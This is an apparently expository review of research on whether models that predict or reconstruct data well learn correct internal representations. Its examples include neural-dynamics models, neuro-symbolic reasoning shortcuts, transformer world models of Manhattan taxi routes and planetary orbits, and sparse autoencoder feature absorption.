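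The test also needs tuning. On the monkey data, readouts fitted from 32 or fewer trials predicted activity less well than the neurons' average rates did, so Dabholkar and Barak used 128 trials. They chose this number and the strength of regularization partly because they separated the models. They used only one real data set, and the few-shot readouts predicted the same neurons that the models had learned to predict in training.

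Few-shot co-smoothing also favors simpler latents, whether or not the brain's own dynamics are simple. A real circuit might have two distinct states that produce the same firing in every recorded neuron. A model that merged them would need fewer trials to fit its readout, and could score higher than a model that correctly kept them separate.

### Circuits trained to perform tasks

Versteeg and colleagues developed the Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit, the source of the three-bit memory network discussed earlier, to test such models on circuits that compute something. They train a network to perform a task, then simulate spikes from the activity of some of its units. The models being tested receive spikes from the held-in neurons.

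An earlier version, which Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) described in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, had three tasks. The October 2026 version has five.

| Simulated circuit | Task | What makes it difficult to model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Bit Flip-Flop | Remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels | Little; it is the introductory test |
| MultiTask | Perform 15 cognitive tasks, such as remembering a direction | The tasks share parts of the same dynamics |
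| RandomTarget | Move a simulated arm to targets and correct for bumps | The arm constantly sends signals back to the circuit |
| PhaseCodedMemory | Store a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation | The input keeps changing, and the neurons fire rarely |
| ChaoticDelayedMatching | Report whether two cues match | Small differences in the latent grow quickly |

The last circuit reflects a change of view. In 2025, Versteeg and colleagues argued that standard chaotic test systems were poor substitutes for neural circuits, partly because unpredictable activity would interfere with stable behavior. By 2026, they described task-trained circuits as a complement to those systems and added this one, which gives the correct answer despite nearly chaotic activity.

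Versteeg and colleagues measure prediction separately from the accuracy of the latents and inputs. Rate R² compares predicted firing rates with the true rates, State R² penalizes latent structure that the true system lacks, and Input R² measures how well the inferred inputs match the true ones. Across 35 models of the three-bit memory, co-smoothing was strongly and linearly related to Rate R². They therefore conclude that co-smoothing is a good measure of how well a model predicts activity, even though larger models had more latent features that were absent from the true system.

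Co-smoothing was much less informative about inputs. The models described earlier that fit the memory circuit well but inferred badly wrong inputs came from a set of LFADS models that differed in how strongly they penalized non-sparse inputs. Raising the penalty improved the inferred inputs until the model began to underfit. The best penalty probably won't transfer to other data, and there is no equivalent of Input R² for real recordings.

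When a model is given the true inputs, even a close match to the true latent is weak evidence that its dynamics are right. In the arm task, a model with purely linear dynamics appeared to recover the main structure of the latent, although it had failed on the much simpler three-bit memory task. All the models received the arm's position, muscle lengths and other signals, so they could copy much of the latent's structure from those inputs without reproducing the circuit's dynamics.

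### Recording only part of a circuit

Held-out neurons still belong to the recorded sample, which is usually a tiny part of the circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that recording only part of a circuit can make one mechanism look like another.

They simulated two circuits that add up a signal over time, as a brain might when it weighs evidence. Both follow the equation

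τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

where z is the neurons' activity, u is the signal, b determines where the signal enters, and J contains the connections between neurons. Without connections, activity decays with a time constant τ. A pattern of activity that J multiplies by λ decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.99 makes it last 100 times longer.

One circuit was a line attractor, in which λ equals 1 for a single pattern, so that pattern does not decay. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and then fades. Every pattern in the chain has λ = 0, but the memory lasts as long as the signal takes to travel along the chain, which is about a second with 100 patterns and τ = 10 milliseconds.

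Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of each circuit's neurons and fitted a linear model with five latent variables. The fit was excellent for both circuits. They calculated a line attractor score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants. Earlier work had treated a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. In the real chain all the time constants are equal, so the correct score is 0.

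The model was too small to represent the chain. Five patterns that each last 10 milliseconds can pass a signal along for only about 50 milliseconds, so the model could reproduce a longer memory only with a slowly decaying pattern. Choosing the smallest latent that explains most of the variance would make the model even smaller here, with at most two latent variables.

A longer recording does not solve the problem. Qian and colleagues proved that if the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain grows, the fitted model approaches a line attractor even with unlimited recording time. Models fitted to a true line attractor also recovered it from a small sample of neurons. Since both circuits produce a fitted line attractor, finding one in the model is poor evidence that the circuit has one.

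The mistake occurred with four fitting methods, which all produced false oscillations in nonlinear circuits when they received data from 5% or 10% of the neurons. Adding hidden units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not remove the oscillations. Withholding some recorded neurons would probably not expose the false mechanism either, since the model reproduces the activity of the whole recorded sample well.

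Missing neurons can also affect the latent itself. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that a latent rebuilt from a very sparse sample of neurons can be far from the true one, even when researchers have the true equations and the true weights of every recorded neuron. Tolle and colleagues had to exclude electrodes at stimulation sites from their human recordings, and point out that this can make an injective readout non-injective. For example, if only one electrode distinguishes two latent states, removing it makes them look identical.

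Information about the wiring can help a model recover the right dynamics. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons drives another. A high-scoring model with unrestricted connections largely missed this influence and used false feedback within the second group instead. When pushed into an extreme state, it oscillated and settled at the wrong speed. Another model, given a map of which connections between the two groups existed but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and settled much as the true circuit did.

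### Short forecasts and long-run behavior

Trials are usually short, and a small error in the update rule may have little effect within one trial. Suppose a circuit holds a value indefinitely, so its rule is z → z, but the fitted rule is z → 0.999z. If the values have a mean of zero, the fitted rule predicts the next step with an FVE of 0.999999. Under the fitted rule, the value shrinks by only 1% after ten steps but by 63% after 1,000, so held-out trials of ten steps would hardly reveal the decay.

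*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forecasting a dynamical system from reconstructing it. A reconstruction must also reproduce the system's long-run behavior, including its attractors and how much time it spends in different regions. A good reconstruction should give good short forecasts, but a model trained to forecast may have the wrong long-run behavior.

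*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) shows that neural ODEs trained on the chaotic Lorenz system can have low test error yet differ greatly in their long-run averages and in how quickly nearby states separate. Ordinary training matched the next state. Training that also matched how the next state changes when the current state changes slightly produced accurate long-run behavior. This additional target came from the true system, so researchers who have only recordings cannot directly apply the method.

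Similarly, the nerve-cell models that Zang and colleagues tested recovered the state of a fast gate but not the rule for how it changes. A gate with time constant τ moves towards its resting value at a rate proportional to 1/τ. An error of 0.01 in the gate's value changes its predicted speed by 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds, but by 0.02 per millisecond if τ is 0.5 milliseconds. Zang and colleagues show that an error in the learned rule can cancel this error or add to it, so models that score similarly on recovering the gate's state can have very different dynamics.

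In a chaotic system, even a correct model's long forecasts eventually fail, because small errors in the starting state grow quickly. In the Lorenz system, a starting error of one millionth grows to around 1 in roughly 13 units of time. Göring and colleagues therefore reject squared error as a test of long-run accuracy. Instead, they compare how much time the model and the true system spend in each region of state space, as well as the shape and stability of their attractors.

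Matching long-run statistics does not show that the latent dynamics are right either. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) introduces a training method that matches how small neighborhoods of states move. DySLIM, an existing method that trains directly on long-run statistics, matched those statistics slightly better, but the new method reproduced local behavior substantially better. Long-run statistics can also miss latent features that the true system lacks. When Versteeg and colleagues compared the overall distributions of predicted and observed activity, the result mostly depended on how well the model fit the data and was not affected by such features.

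No score on the recorded behavior can show whether a model has captured an attractor that the system never visited. Göring and colleagues describe a neuron that can either rest or spike repeatedly, depending on its starting state. If all the training trials show spiking, held-out trials from the same experiment will probably show spiking too, and a model could predict them perfectly without having the resting state. They prove that flexible models without suitable built-in assumptions generally cannot recover such unvisited behavior. If a model misses an attractor, its error over all possible starting states is proportional to the share of those states that lead to the missing attractor, however well it predicts the rest.

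## Can a network's outputs be correct while its internal representation is wrong?

Researchers also train networks to predict an output, such as a taxi's next turn from its previous ones, instead of reconstructing an input. The internal variables such a network computes to produce its output are its latent representation, and they can be wrong even when all its outputs are correct.

### Correct sums from wrong digits

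In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network assigns concepts to an input, and fixed rules turn the concepts into an output. For example, to add two handwritten digits, the network labels each image with a digit, and a rule adds the labels. The training data usually give only the sum, so the labels are latent variables, even though they have familiar names.

Suppose the training data contain only the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, and the network can give the images of each digit any label from 0 to 9. If the labels for images of 0, 1 and 2 are a, b and c, training requires a + b = 1 and a + c = 2. Two labellings satisfy both equations.

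| | Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Sums produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labelling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Wrong labelling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2 |

There are no other solutions, because b would be negative if a were 2 or more. More images of the same two sums would not distinguish between the solutions, however many were added, but the sum 0 + 0 = 0 would. It requires a + a = 0, so a must be 0, b must be 1 and c must be 2.

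The sum 1 + 2 = 3 also excludes the wrong labelling, which gives 0 + 1 = 1, but only if the network labels left and right images in the same way. If it can label them differently, it can label a 1 on the left as 2 and a 2 on the right as 1, and still get 3. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 excludes the wrong labelling in both cases.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It fits the training data as well as any model can, but its concepts are not the true ones. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of solutions equals the number of labellings that give the right output for every training example. In the example above, 2 of the 1,000 possible labellings do this. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2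 = 5. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 labellings give the right sums, and 59 of them are wrong.

Complete data do not always remove shortcuts. In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments, between 83% and 100% of accurate models learned a shortcut even when training covered all 100 pairs of digits. These models could label both images jointly, so they could label a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. The shortcuts disappeared when the architecture made each label depend only on its own digit.

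In a harder test, training covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. Two of the three methods scored 98–99% on the sums but less than 1% on the digits. These are F1 scores, which reach 100% when every label is right. Marconato and colleagues added a reconstruction loss, so that the model also had to redraw the images from its labels and some variables for handwriting style, but the digit scores stayed at 0.1% or lower.

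A reconstruction loss would exclude the wrong labelling in the table, because it gives 0 and 2 the same label and the readout could not draw both correctly. But reconstruction only requires different digits to have different labels. In the harder test, the model could swap the even digits with the odd ones, which keeps the labels distinct and the sums correct. Models trained on two tasks at once, the sum and the product of the digits, did much better in a separate test, scoring at least 98% on the digits. The product would also rule out the wrong labelling in the table, since 0 × 2 = 0 but that labelling gives 1 × 1 = 1.

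*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. These symmetries resemble the rotations that leave a Gaussian model's fit unchanged, but here the ambiguity is between named concepts, so it is easier to overlook.

Wrong concepts can have serious consequences when they are reused for another task. A car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. If the same network drives an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians during one. On real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues' basic model scored 71% on actions and 39% on concepts. Training on labelled concepts raised the concept score to 61% but lowered the action score to 68%, so a developer who compared only the action scores would have chosen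 the model with worse concepts.

### One picture, two networks

A network can also organize its computation differently from the process that produced its training data. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it at every position draws the picture. Plotting one internal neuron's activation at every position shows exactly what that neuron computes.

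The pictures came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated the chosen images, and one line of descent produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

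The two networks' neurons represent the skull differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning.

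Two networks can draw the same symmetric face in different ways. One could convert the horizontal position x to its distance from the centre, |x|, and use that to draw both halves. The other could use separate weights for the left and right halves. Changing a weight that controls eye size would then affect both eyes in the first network but only one in the second.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes one regularity several times in separate places, and "entangled" means that features which should be independent affect one another. One objection is that rotating the neurons' activity might reveal the missing order. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and by changing the weights along random directions instead of one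 at a time. As before, only the evolved network changed in meaningful ways.

This comparison is good evidence that networks with very different internal organization can produce the same output. The evolved network generated the training data, so the true process is known, and the trained network reproduced the output without the evolved network's structure. But the evidence covers only a few pictures, and the evolved networks were unusually well organized. Kumar and colleagues also cannot say which part of the Picbreeder process led to that organization, because the process differed from ordinary training in its algorithm, its growing networks and its lack of a fixed target.

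Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models have the same problem and that it harms their creativity and learning. They support the first claim with examples of inconsistent behavior. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned one general method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover both cases, and its answers don't show which.

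Two studies from November 2026 take up the idea. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that well-organized networks, some of them from Picbreeder, retain more of what they have learned when they learn something new. *Are UFOs Real?* proposes adding an autoencoder-based training loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. Both studies build on the small Picbreeder networks, so the hypothesis about large models remains open.

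### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sequence predictor could learn a city's street map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

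All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. The shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time when given a new start and destination. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model's internal representation is correct, because many different situations allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

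Their own test uses a theorem about systems with a finite number of states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one and not the other, though it may be many steps long. This gives two measures:

- **Compression** compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The score falls when the model accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.
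- **Distinction** compares routes that lead to different states. The score falls when the model fails to separate them by the continuations that are legal after only one.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability. The detour columns below show the share of rides that stayed legal.

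| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (precision) | No detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Disturbed shortest | ~100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The difference matters when a route includes a detour. A driver with a correct map can recover from a wrong turn, but the two models trained on shortest routes usually could not. The random-walk model did much better, probably because its training data included many inefficient routes.

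Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

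### A good map behind bad routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. To find a direction representing each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

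The model also represented the streets. A linear probe given a legal move and the model's activations at an intersection found the correct next intersection 89% of the time. Changing the represented position changed the model's next move in the expected way, so the model was using the map to choose its moves.

The model takes illegal turns when it confuses one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 directions in a space where about 240 dimensions hold 90% of their variation, so the directions overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. A similar direction can then become stronger, and the model chooses a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the map remains available and that the model mainly fails to locate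 the taxi on it.

They tested this explanation by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score therefore partly measured something other than the map. In 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, the activations indicated it correctly every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, during long continuations.

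This is strong evidence that the random-walk model had a good map, and that a map drawn from a model's mistakes can be much worse than the one inside it. Poor outputs show that some part of a model has failed, but not that its representation is wrong. This evidence does not extend to the models trained on shortest routes. In those models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, and their street probe was right 24% and 12% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' probe had done better at finding the current intersection in these models, so the size of the deficit depends on the method. But these models still support the conclusion that a model can get nearly every next turn right without a usable map.

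A model can also produce better routes with a less accurate internal map. A smaller random-walk model kept 96.7% of rides legal, compared with 91.5% for the large one, because it was better at keeping track of its position. But its street probe was right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for the large model's.

Researchers have also tried to improve the map through training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next latent state as well as the next turn. This method reached a compression score of 0.71, the highest of the four training methods compared. Beckmann and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of the street probe from 82% to 95% in models of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from predicting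 several turns at once. These results suggest that some prediction tasks make a better latent representation more likely but do not guarantee one.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

An incorrect latent may become apparent only when someone uses it for a new purpose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of new positions had an R² above 0.9999. They asked whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's motion depends on its mass, relative position and relative velocity.

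The inductive bias probe tests which new functions a trained model learns easily. A small data set is compatible with many functions, so how the model extrapolates from it depends on which inputs the model already treats as similar. For example, suppose a model has learned to track a walker along a line of five positions. From position 1, the move sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. The experimenter gives each position a random value of 0 or 1, then fine-tunes the model on some sequences labeled with the value of their final position. If the model organizes sequences by final position, it should now give the same answer for both. Across many such data sets, its answers for two different positions should also differ about as often as their random values do.

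Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' true state. Its predictions were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted forces poorly. In a further experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state, so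 the task was possible.

These results show that the model did not readily apply Newton's law, but not why. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so the vectors for neighboring bins were initially no more related than those for distant bins. Even after training, a linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate distances and the forces that depend on them.

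Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that the models learned to correct small errors. The models learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

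There is a simple reason for the second result. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion approximately follows

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The models that fit ellipses also predicted better, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Selecting a model by prediction error would therefore have picked the one with the less accurate representation of force.

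These planets do follow ellipses, so it would be unfair to call the ellipse wrong. If we know the star's mass and the direction of travel, we can describe the planet's state by its position and velocity, or by the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the planet's place on it. Each description uses four numbers, and we can calculate either from the other, as with the interchangeable latents discussed earlier. The Newtonian description is more useful if a second star arrives or a rocket fires, because the planet then leaves its ellipse but the law of force still applies.

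Liu and colleagues used one time interval and the same star mass throughout, so they did not test whether a model can learn how force depends on mass. They also had to know which quantities to probe for. Their result makes the 2025 failure look less like a general limit of transformers, but it supports the point that models that predict accurately can learn different descriptions.

### Which test should a world model have to pass?

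A world model is a network's internal representation of the system behind its data, but researchers disagree about what it must do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a minimal standard, under which a simple function, such as a linear map, must convert the network's internal state into a simplified state of the world. The network does not have to simulate the results of actions. The random-walk taxi model easily meets this standard, even though it sometimes gets lost.

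Vafa and colleagues object that probes can find several descriptions of the state in the same activations without showing which one the network uses, so they prefer to test behavior. Beckmann and colleagues object, conversely, that several mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so a behavioral failure does not show which part is at fault. Both objections are right, and the taxi studies illustrate them. A probe alone would have missed the failures under detours, but those failures made the model's map look much worse than it was when considered without other evidence.

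Models trained on the board game Othello show how much the choice of test can matter. A 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on lists of moves represented the state of the board. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested two models from that study. The model trained on randomly generated games scored well on compression and distinction and handled detours almost perfectly, while the model trained on championship games failed all three tests. The two had scored about equally on the older tests.

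In 2025, Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to Othello models, with less favorable results. When they fine-tuned the models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but usually had exactly the same legal next moves as the true board. This suggests that the models grouped boards by their legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, which represented intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. That model still had a map, and the grouping even helped it, because confusing two such intersections does not immediately lead to an illegal turn. Grouping by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fuller representation.

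The same question applies to large language models, but the evidence is harder to interpret because their training data are so broad. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, and its compression score was only 0.21. They did not examine its internals, so the score may partly reflect errors in reasoning rather than in its representation of the puzzle.

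Average scores can miss rare failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) therefore uses an adversary that searches for legal sequences of chess moves after which a model will make an illegal move. A single such sequence proves that the model does not fully follow the rules of chess, but a failed search is little evidence that it does. Finding the cause of an illegal move would still require examining the model's internals.

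Whether a model needs to pass the stricter tests depends on its use. The shortest-route models were excellent at predicting the next turn of an ordinary ride. If a model will be used for new tasks, its score on the inductive bias probe is useful, because Othello models with better scores also learned new functions of the board more accurately, such as which player had more pieces.

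## Do sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations well find the model's real features?

Vafa and colleagues could compare their taxi models with a real map of Manhattan. Researchers who train SAEs on a language model have no list of the model's real features to compare with, so they need some other reason to think that an SAE with accurate reconstructions has found them.

### Why sparsity might reveal the true features

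The case for SAEs starts from the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An activation x is then a sum,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. For any one input nearly all the strengths are zero, so the overlaps cause little confusion.

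An SAE tries to undo this sum. Its encoder computes z = σ(Wx + c), where W and c are learned and σ sets most of the results to zero. Its readout computes x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b. The learned directions d₁ to dₘ make up the SAE's dictionary. The standard training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where λ sets how heavily the SAE pays for using its latents. Newer designs control the number of active latents, L0, more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps k on average but lets the number vary from one activation to the next. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.

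Reconstruction alone cannot identify the true dictionary. Suppose two features usually occur one at a time, so most activations lie along one of two lines. Any two non-parallel directions in the same plane can reconstruct every activation if their strengths can be positive or negative. But only directions along the two lines can reconstruct most of them with one latent each. Sparsity can therefore rule out rotated dictionaries, much as non-Gaussian factors rule out rotations in independent component analysis. This works only if the true dictionary is the sparsest one that fits.

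### When the sparsest dictionary is wrong

If two features have perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1, and b occurs only together with a, then the network's activations are either a or a + b. The true dictionary {a, b} uses two latents to reconstruct a + b, each with a strength of 1. The dictionary {a, (a + b)/√2} uses only one, with a strength of √2. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty when the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths. Its first latent is inactive whenever b is present, so it doesn't mark every occurrence of a.

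Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and showed that SAEs learn it. They simulated four features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made the second feature, which occurs in 5% of activations, appear only alongside the first, which occurs in 25%. This time the SAE learned the absorbed dictionary, which uses 0.25 latents per activation for these two features, instead of the true dictionary, which uses 0.30.

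The first latent's direction still matched the first feature perfectly, although the latent missed a fifth of that feature's occurrences. A check that compares only directions would count this latent as a success. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise reports that, even in an excellent SAE, 9% of matches are near-perfect but have no causal effect.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a real language model, Google's small Gemma-2-2B, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. They looked for latents that track a word's first letter. One latent appeared to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", while a second latent specific to "short" did. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first one's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed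 a similar amount along that direction. Removing the second latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. Removing it had no significant effect if they first took out the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S".

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, gives an example of absorption in which a latent fires on 95% of words beginning with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. People usually name a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. This cannot reveal absorption, because those inputs all begin with S and the missed words are not among them. A similar gap would matter a good deal in a latent meant to flag deception, because the latent would miss some deceptive cases.

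Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

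Absorption does not destroy information, because someone who knew that the "short" latent also carried "starts with S" could read both off correctly. The absorbed dictionary is in that sense another of the equivalent descriptions that fit the same data, and the error is in the label. Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has, for example, one latent for capital L and another for small l. Together they still cover every word that starts with L, so splitting need not mislead anyone.

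### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Korznikov and colleagues list another known distortion, feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. The example of a and b shows why this can happen. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, and a occurs in 25% of activations and b in 5%, always with a. If the latent points exactly along a, it misses b and the mean squared error is 0.05. If it points along a + 0.24b, the error falls to about 0.038. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower for the mixed direction than for the true one, even without a sparsity penalty.

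An SAE with enough latents can also learn the wrong features if its sparsity level is wrong. Suppose that a alone, b alone and the pair a + b are equally common, and that a TopK SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the true dictionary, it has to drop a feature from every pair, which gives an average squared error of 0.33. The error falls to 0.13 with a wrong dictionary, in which the first direction is turned about 32 degrees from a towards b and used for both a and a + b.

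If the same SAE may use two latents at a time, the true dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, but so do many others. One is {(2a − b)/√5, b}, which produces all three kinds of activation without negative strengths. Loosening the limit too far therefore allows the same mixing of features that too strict a limit favors.

In practice nobody knows the right sparsity level, and the reconstruction score gives little help in finding it. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The choice had little effect on FVE, though the language model generally performed better on reconstructions from the SAEs with a target L0 of 160. They still present their consistently substantial FVE as evidence that the SAEs are effective overall, which is the inference this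 section questions.

The sparsity level affects what the latents mean. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents at a low L0 tended to miss many words but rarely fired on the wrong ones, while those at a high L0 caught most of the right words but also fired on others. The cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. They warn against treating either range as optimal, because the results also varied by letter. No single latent did as well as a linear probe at any level.

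### A test with 3,200 known features

These examples have only two features, but Korznikov and colleagues tested the same question at a more realistic scale, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation contained about 20 features with varying positive strengths. The SAEs' 3,200 latents and target L0 of 20 matched the data. The features occurred independently, so no hierarchy could cause absorption. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

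In the first version, where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU also recovered almost none, as did Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on every activation, which gives training fewer alternative ways to represent the data.

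In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks. Here the three designs mentioned earlier explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK explained about the same amount of variance but recovered 43% of the features, about five times as many.

Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. Given the range of frequencies in this simulation, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss more than half of the features with almost no loss in its reconstruction score.

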